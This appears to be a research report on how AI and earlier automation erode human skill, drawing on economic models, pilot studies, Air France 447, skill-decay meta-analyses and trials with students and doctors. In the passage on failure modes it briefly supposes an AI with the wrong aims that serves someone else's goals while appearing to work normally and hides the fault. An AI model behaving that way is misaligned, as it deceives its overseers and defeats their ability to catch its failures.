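An employer may let skill go even if it knows exactly what will happen. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a decision-maker who chooses how much of a worker's job to give to AI. Unassisted practice builds the worker's skill, AI use erodes it, and the decision-maker foresees both effects. Output is

(1 − u)S + (a + bS − cu)u

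where u is how intensively the worker uses AI and S is the worker's skill. The AI contributes a whatever the worker's skill, b measures how much its contribution depends on that skill, and c makes each further increase in AI use less productive.

Suppose a is 0.8, b is 1, c is 0.15 and full skill is 1, so output without AI is also 1. Skill adjusts at 30 per cent a year. The table compares a worker who plans ten years ahead and chooses her own AI use with one whose manager plans only three years ahead.

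| | No AI | Worker chooses | Manager chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use (u) | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Output at first | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.65 |
| Output in the long run | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Skill in the long run | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Lifetime value to the worker (no AI = 100) | 100 | 100.4 | 90 |

The worker accepts a small permanent loss because the gains come first. Her output stays above its old level for about five years and ends up about 4 per cent below it. The manager hands everything over to the AI because the two together produce up to 1.65 while the worker's skill lasts, even though the AI produces only 0.65 without a skilled worker. This uses up skill that somebody else built, but output doesn't fall below its old level for three and a half years, by which time the manager has probably moved on.

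Caosun and Aral use the term *augmentation trap* for cases in which a worker ends up worse off over her lifetime than if nobody had adopted AI. A worker who chooses how much AI to use and accounts for everything she will lose can't fall into the trap, because she could choose to use none. The trap can arise when her manager's time horizon is much shorter than hers, or when her employer ignores the value her skill has outside the job, such as a better chance of finding another one. The model assumes that her income equals her output, but a worker on a fixed salary might lose little until she looked for new work.

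The manager's choice is less extreme when c is larger. In the paper's example of the two horizons, the manager chooses an AI use of 0.26 and the worker would choose 0.14, which leaves the worker's skill 14 per cent lower than she would like. The model assumes that AI use never builds skill, although some tools may teach. But it also assumes that half of any lost skill returns within 2.3 years once practice resumes, which is too optimistic if Battu is right about thresholds.

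An employer who tracked only output would not notice the loss of skill in time, because output rises at first whenever adopting AI is worthwhile. Caosun and Aral suggest testing workers without AI to see whether they are keeping their skill.

### What novices lose when entry-level work changes

Novices have the most to lose. Caosun and Aral find that when the AI's contribution depends little on the worker's skill, the skill levels of novices and experienced workers can diverge permanently. In one example, where full skill is 5, anyone who starts below 1.67 relies on AI more and more and ends up with no skill (never-skilling), while anyone who starts above 1.67 uses little or no AI and becomes fully expert. A manager with a slightly shorter planning horizon can leave a novice below that threshold.

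Catrinescu extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors become seniors by practising on work that the AI can't yet do, and they get less of this practice as they delegate more and the AI covers more tasks. In the main scenario, the firm is producing new seniors at 36 per cent of the old rate by 2035. This hardly affects output at that point, because the existing seniors have long careers. The firm fails to complete 1.5 per cent of its work properly in 2035 and 9 per cent in 2050. Giving juniors a fifth of the hardest work to do unaided raises the production of new seniors to 59 per cent of the old rate, but it lowers each year's output by about 4 per cent, so a manager judged on this year's output won't choose it. Catrinescu had to assume several of the most important rates, so the dates are not forecasts.

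Even if firms keep their entry-level jobs, novices may learn less in them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which automation slows the spread of tacit knowledge even though every novice stays in work. Each novice works for one expert, absorbs that expert's know-how and later becomes equally skilled. Only the better experts find it worthwhile to take on novices, and each takes on more than one, so the best methods spread from generation to generation.

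In Ide's example, there are as many novices as experts, and each expert who takes on novices needs 1.7 of them, so only the top 59 per cent of experts have any. When AI takes over more of the routine tasks, each expert needs only 1.2. The novices that the best experts no longer need go to weaker experts who previously had none, so the top 83 per cent of experts now have novices. Nobody is out of work, but the average novice learns from a worse expert and will have less to pass on.

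Output jumps by 68 per cent when the automation arrives, because machines are better at the routine tasks and more experts are producing. But growth per generation falls from 30 to 10 per cent. Three generations later, output is about what it would have been without the new automation, and after that it is lower.

Novices would pay to keep training with the best experts if they could, but they can't borrow against skill they don't yet have, because a lender can't repossess it. Their wages also can't fall below zero, so they can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. The best experts therefore have too little reason to keep training novices, and if we give enough weight to future generations, the economy would have been better off without the new automation.

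The result reverses if AI saves experts so much time that they can run more projects and train more novices in total. New kinds of work for novices also speed up learning, and automating tasks from which novices learn nothing does no harm. It isn't yet clear which effect is larger. Ide cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment at firms adopting generative AI fell by 9 per cent relative to other firms, while senior employment was unaffected. This fits the pessimistic case, but no study has followed the displaced juniors to see who trains them instead.

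Catrinescu notes that the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a skills mismatch. IBM has announced that it will triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, partly to secure its future senior staff. Large employers that foresee a shortage of senior staff may therefore be willing to pay to prevent it.

The claim that a first job has lasting effects has better support, although the evidence is not about AI. Ide cites a study by Oyer of economists who entered a weak academic job market. They started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years afterwards.

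### When the employer is a government

None of these papers models a government, so the following is reasoning from models of firms.

For skills that only the state uses, such as deciding asylum claims, a government resembles the firm in Singh and colleagues' model whose workers can't leave. It doesn't have to worry that a rival will hire the people it has trained, so Becker's objection to paying for training mostly disappears. But it also doesn't need to attract workers by offering them the chance to build skill. Its only motive for maintaining these skills is to have a fallback, and that motive weakens as the AI becomes more reliable.

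If the reserve lapses, the government also has nowhere to hire replacements. A company that has let its accountants go can recruit from other companies, at least while they still train accountants, but asylum caseworkers from another country would know different law.

Short electoral horizons encourage ministers to use up human skill. In the worked example of the augmentation trap, a minister who planned five years ahead would set AI use at 67 per cent. Output would rise by 47 per cent at first, stay above its old level for four years and eventually settle 20 per cent below it. Judging ministers on how fast they adopt AI, as the United Arab Emirates plans to, also encourages them to use up skill.

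The public would bear most of the harm from a failure. In the hypothetical appeals office, suppose that claimants bore most of the £5 million and the agency bore a tenth of it in overtime and legal costs. With a 10 per cent annual chance of failure, the reserve would be worth £500,000 a year to the country but only £50,000 to the agency, which would save money by cancelling it. Few citizens would object, because hardly anyone has a reason to study the staffing of an office they may never need.

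A government also has powers that no firm has. It can tax the people who benefit from the reserve, so it doesn't need trainees or individual employers to pay. It can make training compulsory across a profession, which stops employers from leaving the cost to their rivals. It could also subsidise junior posts under its best officials, in line with one of Ide's proposals.

A government can also share one reserve of skilled staff among many offices, which makes it much cheaper for each. This works if the offices' AI systems fail at different times. If every office uses the same company's model, one fault could disable all their systems at once, and a team large enough for one office would have to cover fifty.

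Governments pay for some skills they hope not to use, such as those of soldiers and firefighters. But a fire brigade goes out every week, so residents can see what their taxes buy. A reserve of appeal referees might have nothing to do for ten years, and a government short of money could cut it without most voters noticing until the AI failed.

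## What happened to human skill in earlier automation?

A reserve of appeal referees is useful only if the referees can still write sound rulings when the AI fails. Any economic model of the reserve needs an assumption about how quickly that ability fades. Earlier automation provides some evidence. Plant operators, pilots, drivers and schoolchildren have all handed work to machines, and researchers have tested some of them without those machines.

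### Why automation makes the remaining job harder

The classic argument comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can because they think operators are unreliable. This leaves operators with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, above all monitoring the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation removes what operators need to do these two tasks.

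Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. An operator who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again. That operator also has to take over when something is wrong with the process, which requires more skill than usual.

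Operators also need to know how the plant behaves. People recall most easily what they use often, and Bainbridge thought they could learn a plant's behavior only by controlling it and seeing the results. The supervisors of the first automated plants had once run them by hand. She warned that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations couldn't be expected to have. She was describing never-skilling, decades before the same concern arose about junior lawyers and chatbots. An operator also has to know the plant's current state. Manual operators used to come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but someone responding to a sudden alarm can't.

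Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can alert operators to faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A control system may hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too big to control. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the operator can only judge whether those decisions look acceptable. The plant installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, so when the operator disagrees with the computer's decision, it is unclear which judgement should prevail.

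Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on human training. Singh and colleagues' model of the human fallback implies the same. Simulators help only partly, because they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of.

Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's experiments and doesn't measure how much skill operators had lost. It describes a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Evidently, some people will practise even when their employer doesn't want them to. Bainbridge connects the operators' behaviour to the value people place on their own skill. Without that skill, the job is boring but still carries a lot of responsibility.

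### What airline pilots had forgotten

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it. In the simulator, they flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (the climb away from an abandoned landing) with varying amounts of automation.

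The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the aids switched off. When they flew arrivals without the aids, they went off course on one of 48 assigned courses. They strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed seven times in 48, compared with four times on autopilot.

The thinking skills needed for flying had deteriorated much more. Without the flight management computer, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do early in their training. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment and find the beacon, but many then lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the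 exercise without a significant error.

Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three faults. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but they were worse at working out what to do. When one altimeter failed, five pilots never checked the others, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. In the hardest test, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false. All but one pilot followed the false readings until the control column shook to warn of a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Half the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two stall warnings, but the others had between four and 13.

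The study can't prove that these pilots had lost any skill, because nobody tested them before they started using automation. It also exaggerates the contrast between manual and cognitive skills. Eleven of the pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off but other aids on, whereas none had practised beacon navigation, so some of the difference may be due to practice rather than the type of skill. The co-pilot was told not to point out problems, so a real crew would probably do better. But a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found a similar difference between the two kinds of skill in pilots who hadn't flown for four months, which makes the result more credible.

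What pilots do while the automation is working may matter as much as how often they use it. An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had drifted away from the flight 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 per cent when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with so few pilots the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, though weaker pilots might just be more prone to daydreaming. Classroom or simulator practice doesn't guarantee that pilots keep their skills either. Seven pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the faults no better than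 the rest, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

### The loss of Air France flight 447

Five years before that study appeared, a real crew faced false airspeeds on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure the aircraft's speed, causing false readings that lasted about a minute at most. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall. The captain was resting, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. In less than a minute, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could keep flying. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

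The official French investigation attributed much of this to training. Neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had experienced stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and with warning. The investigators also criticised the cockpit design. The crew received no message that the measured airspeeds disagreed, and the guidance bars on the display repeatedly disappeared and reappeared, sometimes indicating that the pilot should raise the nose. The stall warning cut out at very low measured speeds, so lowering the nose, which was the right response, could set it off again.

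Nobody had taught the co-pilots in this accident to fly by hand at cruising altitude, so for that skill, never-skilling is a better description than deskilling. Accounts of the accident often say the pilots forgot how to fly because the autopilot did it for them, but the investigators didn't conclude that. They also didn't treat the accident as the failure of two unusually bad pilots. Crews in earlier incidents had also failed to use the unreliable-airspeed procedure and had tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. Poor teamwork contributed too, because the captain had left without clearly naming his replacement and the two co-pilots' cooperation broke down under stress.

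Flying has nevertheless become much safer. *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* (Transportation Today, 2026) quotes the director general of the International Air Transport Association (IATA) as saying that there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. IATA (2026) counts eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, fatal accidents from loss of control in flight, the kind that destroyed flight 447, are 91 per cent less common on the newest generation of jets than on the one before. The newest jets have computers that keep them within safe limits, and none has had a fatal accident of this kind in the past decade. Airbus sells these jets, and they differ from older ones in other ways, so the computers may not account for all of the improvement.

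These totals already include any accidents caused by pilots' loss of skill, so even if automation has weakened those skills, it has very probably prevented more deaths than it has caused. But airlines achieved this record with two trained pilots in each cockpit, and many of those pilots learned on less automated aircraft. This record doesn't show how safe flying would be with pilots who had never learned to fly without the computers.

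### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from studies that trained people, left them without practice and then tested them again. Performance fell by an average of 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive ones. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person's score after the break would have ranked at about the 23rd percentile of scores straight after training for physical tasks, and about the 13th for cognitive tasks. Accuracy fell much more than speed (1.00 standard deviations against 0.32), which suggests that people out of practice may work almost as fast as before but make more mistakes. An office that monitored only how quickly its referees finished a practice case could easily miss the decline.

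These averages are rough. Studies with breaks of one to three months found smaller losses than those with breaks of one to two weeks, presumably because they tested different tasks. Only three of the results involve a break of more than a year, and 88 per cent of the original data came from laboratories.

Tatel and Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) covers far more evidence, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. People who didn't use a skill lost half of their accuracy gains from training after about six and a half months, and half of their speed gains after about 13. Caosun and Aral's worked example of the augmentation trap assumed that an unused skill takes 2.3 years to fall by half, so the real loss could be two to four times as fast as that. However, the meta-analysis measures loss from the end of training, and an official with twenty years of practice would probably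 forget more slowly than someone who had just finished a course.

The evidence fits governance work poorly. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the article, counts only skills that involve physical action, such as inserting a breathing tube, so it would exclude writing a ruling. Arthur and colleagues included problem-solving and decisions, but mostly in laboratory exercises. The direction of the difference is still informative, since drafting, judging and negotiating are almost entirely mental.

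Tatel also cites a study of medical students two years after they first qualified in first aid and basic life support. Only 5 per cent could still pass the test. A reserve referee who takes one course and then waits for an emergency is in a similar position, which suggests that a certificate is weak evidence that the reserve could do the job.

### Satellite navigation and calculators

Outside the workplace, satellite navigation is the most familiar example of a possible loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Dahmani and Bohbot, who found that habitual users had worse spatial memory of the kind that depends on the hippocampus, a region of the brain, and that their memory declined more steeply over three years. The result is plausible but not conclusive, because people whose spatial memory is already getting worse have a good reason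 to use satellite navigation more. Following people over time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Margondai and colleagues contrast this with a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This finding has the opposite weakness, because people in the early stages of impairment may give up their devices. Both findings could be true, since a person might become worse at finding her way but otherwise stay cognitively healthy.

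Calculators are the best counterexample to a general fear of deskilling. According to Margondai and colleagues, two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that students who used calculators became better at calculation and problem-solving. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, assumes, without offering evidence, that calculators weakened mental arithmetic within a generation. That might be true of adults who haven't done a sum on paper since school, whom the classroom studies don't cover. But the studies show that using a tool for part of a task need not stop people from learning the task.

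### Why some skills survived

Three conditions explain most of the difference between these cases: whether people learned the basics first, whether they kept practising, and what happens when the tool fails.

| Skill | Learned without the tool? | Practice since then | If the tool fails | What happened to the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand | Yes, thoroughly | Occasional, mostly with some aids on | The pilot must fly at once | Mostly intact |
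| Navigating without the computer | Yes, thoroughly | None | The pilot must keep track of position | Frequent, sometimes serious errors |
| Handling a high-altitude stall (flight 447) | No | None | The crew has about a minute | Missing when needed |
| Finding the way without satellite navigation | Usually | Varies from person to person | The driver may get lost | Probably some decline |
| School mathematics with calculators | Taught alongside the tool | Continues in lessons | The student works it out on paper | Maintained or improved |

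Learning the basics first is valuable but doesn't protect a skill permanently. All 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had learned beacon navigation well, and nearly all made significant errors after years without using it. Calculators may have done students no harm mainly because teachers kept teaching and testing mathematics. If schools had bought calculators and cancelled the lessons, the results would surely have been different. A government that gives its referees an AI tool and stops asking them to write rulings is more like a school that cancels the lessons.

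How often a tool fails affects both how well people keep the skill it replaces and how much they need that skill. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with alarms throughout the day get plenty of experience controlling the plant. A calculator hardly ever fails, so it matters little if an adult forgets how to do long division. Losing a skill is more worrying when the tool fails too rarely to keep people in practice but can do serious damage when it does. Autopilots fit that description, and an AI that runs a country's benefits system probably would too.

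The record also covers only one of the three assumptions about AI. Autopilots and calculators sometimes fail, but neither could serve someone else's aims while appearing to work normally. The closest parallel to an AI that could is Bainbridge's control system that hides a growing fault. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, but an AI with the wrong aims would not do so. If an AI were both capable and faithful, the calculator would be the better comparison, and losing the skill might matter as little as losing long division.

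### What carries over to governance

Bainbridge's argument applies directly to officials who check an AI's work, as *The oversight paradox* argues for public administration. It cites simulator studies in which pilots went wrong about 55 per cent of the time even though they had access to information that would have exposed the automation's mistake. It argues that the European Union's AI Act can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that the person will know when to.

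Officials have the advantage of more time than pilots. The crew of flight 447 had less than a minute before the aircraft left its safe limits, while a referee who suspects that a draft is wrong can spend a day looking up the law or asking a colleague. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Ministry staff who are out of practice are therefore less likely than an out-of-practice crew to cause a disaster within minutes, and they can relearn some skills as they work.

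In another respect, losing a skill is worse in governance than in aviation, because people learn of their mistakes later, if at all. A pilot who drifts 300 feet from the assigned altitude sets off an alert, but a referee who misreads a statute might hear about it months later if the claimant appeals, and never if she doesn't. Bainbridge's account of learning implies that this delay makes a skill harder both to acquire and to restore.

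People also disagree about what counts as an error in governance tasks. Casner and colleagues could measure their pilots' errors in knots and feet. Reviewers can check a citation in a ruling, but two experienced referees may reach different conclusions about whether a witness was credible, and nobody can say with certainty that a negotiator should have got better terms. An agency would therefore struggle to prove to a sceptical finance ministry that its staff had lost judgement, or to measure how much they had lost.

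Simulators are rare too. An appeals office could have referees write rulings on old cases. This would be cheap and fairly realistic, but the file would show only what an earlier referee decided, not whether the decision was right. Drafting a law or negotiating a treaty is much harder to rehearse because the result depends on how other people respond over months or years.

Finally, aviation investigates its failures unusually well. Searchers recovered flight 447's recorders from the ocean 23 months after the crash, and investigators could then reconstruct the crew's actions almost second by second. A court or ministry whose staff gradually lose their judgement leaves no comparable record. Jacob Sherson, a researcher at Aarhus University quoted by Communications of the ACM, expects deskilling from AI to "be visible only in hindsight". In government, deskilling may be hard to see even then,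 because outsiders could blame a bad decision on politics, a lack of money or the law itself.

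## What does using AI do to people's skills?

Pilots lost navigation skills over years of flying with a computer that did one fixed job, whereas a chatbot can take over almost any kind of written work in an afternoon. Researchers have begun to test what people can do once they lose access to a chatbot. The main tests have involved students, online volunteers, programmers and doctors rather than officials, so the results apply to governance only by analogy.

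Using AI may affect people's skills in three ways that are easy to confuse. People may do worse in the minutes after losing access to it, beginners may learn less than they would have without it, and experts may permanently lose an ability. The brief dip might wear off by the next morning, but a lasting loss among experts could leave an agency without staff who can do the work when the AI is unavailable. Randomised trials have shown the brief dip and found that beginners learn less with some kinds of AI help. There is much less evidence that experts permanently lose abilities.

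### Worse performance as soon as the AI is gone

The best evidence on the immediate effect comes from three randomised trials by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people online in the United States. In the first trial, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and one group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and both groups did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The second trial repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading-comprehension questions.

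| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: comparison group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second trial. But the 17-point gap in the first trial overstates the AI's effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers screened everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank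 to six points.

In the second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers. When they later worked without the AI, they solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the comparison group. This suggests that asking for hints does no harm, but people chose how to use the AI. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89 per cent, 12 points more than the comparison group. The two groups had almost the same experience, so the gap probably reflects existing differences between the people in them. Such differences could also explain part of the lower score among those who asked for answers. The groups did about equally well on a pretest, but it had only three easy problems.

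Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and keep people from finding out what they can do. A simpler explanation is that the comparison group had just practised on a dozen fraction problems and the AI group mostly hadn't. That explanation fits the reading trial, where the gap was 13 points, less well because five practice questions teach an adult little about reading.

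The trials lasted about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately afterwards, so they can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with daily use. The stakes were also low. Volunteers earned about $3 regardless of their answers, and an appeals referee whose AI goes down while a claimant is waiting would presumably try harder.

Other experiments have found no such harm. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Karny and colleagues saw people do better with AI and detected neither a loss of skill nor any learning afterwards. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had used AI did not reliably outperform a comparison group once they worked alone, but they rated their own success in those unassisted rounds more highly. Among 97 participants, those who scored higher with the AI tended to score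 lower without it, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). An agency that chose its reserve of human experts by their results with AI could therefore pick the wrong people.

### Beginners who learn less

A dip in performance matters more if it shows up in an exam weeks later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known trial, in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) followed about 1,000 high-school students for a semester. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without it, but 17 per cent worse in an exam they took without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that the harm largely disappeared in a third group, whose tutor was designed to support their work instead of doing it for them. This doesn't show that the tutor taught students more than ordinary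 practice would have.

Adults learning a skill for work may have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some programmers access to AI while they learned an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, those with access showed less mastery of the library when tested, and how much they learned seemed to depend on how they used the AI. Liu and colleagues call this a small study. They also cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates still did worse some time after finishing AI-assisted coursework.

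Rismanchian and colleagues studied what happens when students decide for themselves when to use AI, drawing on ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics programme. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 per cent in high school and 9 per cent in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who presumably had less freedom to use chatbots.

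Rismanchian and colleagues checked whether students had simply become faster at word problems by looking at a college placement test that some students take under supervision and others take alone. Students working alone sped up on word problems, while supervised students didn't. Supervised students also remembered less. Their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, which would reduce a 60 per cent chance of a correct answer to about 53 per cent. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent. A college that saw only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that its students were learning much more.

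This is strong evidence that students now study differently, and weaker evidence that they learn less. The result on memory rests on 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be from 2 to 44 per cent. Rismanchian and colleagues also had to infer AI use from the pattern of times and scores. The study times and test results come from separate datasets, so they can't show that the students who used AI most also forgot most. Still, the results agree with Bastani's experiment, which has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

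These studies are good evidence that beginners learn less when AI does the exercises for them. They don't show that beginners who use AI never become competent. A semester or a single library is a small part of a professional education, and no trial has followed trainees until they became experts. Nevada's agency recommends its appeals tool for training new referees. The tool writes the whole ruling, so the more worrying comparison is with the students who had unrestricted access.

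### Do experts lose skills they already had?

The most widely cited evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it.

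The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without the AI. If the AI caused this fall, roughly one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the doctors would previously have found.

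The study can't establish why detection rates fell, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Other changes that winter could have produced the same result. For example, Poland suspended its national screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their autumn rates had been unusually high by chance.

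Differences between the patients don't easily explain the result. More of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, the odds of finding one were still 31 per cent lower. But on days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no better than before they had any AI, even though similar tools raise detection by about eight percentage points in randomised trials. Either the doctors' own searching had deteriorated so much that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else was lowering detection with or without the AI.

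Margondai and colleagues report another objection, that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But doctors find only about six advanced adenomas for every hundred colonoscopies, so a study of this size could easily miss a moderate decline.

Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have changed their habits without losing any skill. Three months is a short time in which to forget something they had practised for 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when an AI was also checking it for growths. Doctors used to waiting for the AI's marker might search less thoroughly without it, yet still recognise an adenoma when they see one. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may also shift their attention to other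 parts of the job, such as checking blind spots. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than definitive answers.

The closest thing to a replication, which Mori also worked on, appeared in June 2026. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally after its removal. It counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

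| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed entirely) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed entirely) |

The experienced Norwegian doctors performed about as well after using the AI as before. The inexperienced doctors found more growths while using it. Afterwards, their performance was not clearly better or worse than at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

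Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians hardly relied on the AI, since it didn't help them even when it was on and some users found its sound signal disturbing. If so, the study provides little evidence about dependence. It also included only six experienced doctors, and its results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in their odds of finding a growth to a 12 per cent rise. A loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in this group, but a smaller one remains possible.

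*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 journal editorial, describes a longer study that is also reassuring. Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years and found no decline in how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI, and doctors may improve over three years anyway. By contrast, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive at first but then gradually lost expertise.

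Lasting skill loss in experts is therefore plausible but unproven. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that existing studies of generative AI are too short to establish a decline that persists after people stop using it. The colonoscopy studies may also understate the risk to officials, because the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. A referee would get far less practice than that if every ruling began as an AI draft.

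### Why surveys settle little

Surveys are a weak substitute for these tests. Margondai and colleagues describe one by Lee and colleagues, who asked 319 office workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. People who trusted the AI more said they had thought less critically, but the survey relied on their memory of how much effort they made and did not measure the ability they had left. Gerlich's survey found that heavier users of AI scored lower on critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

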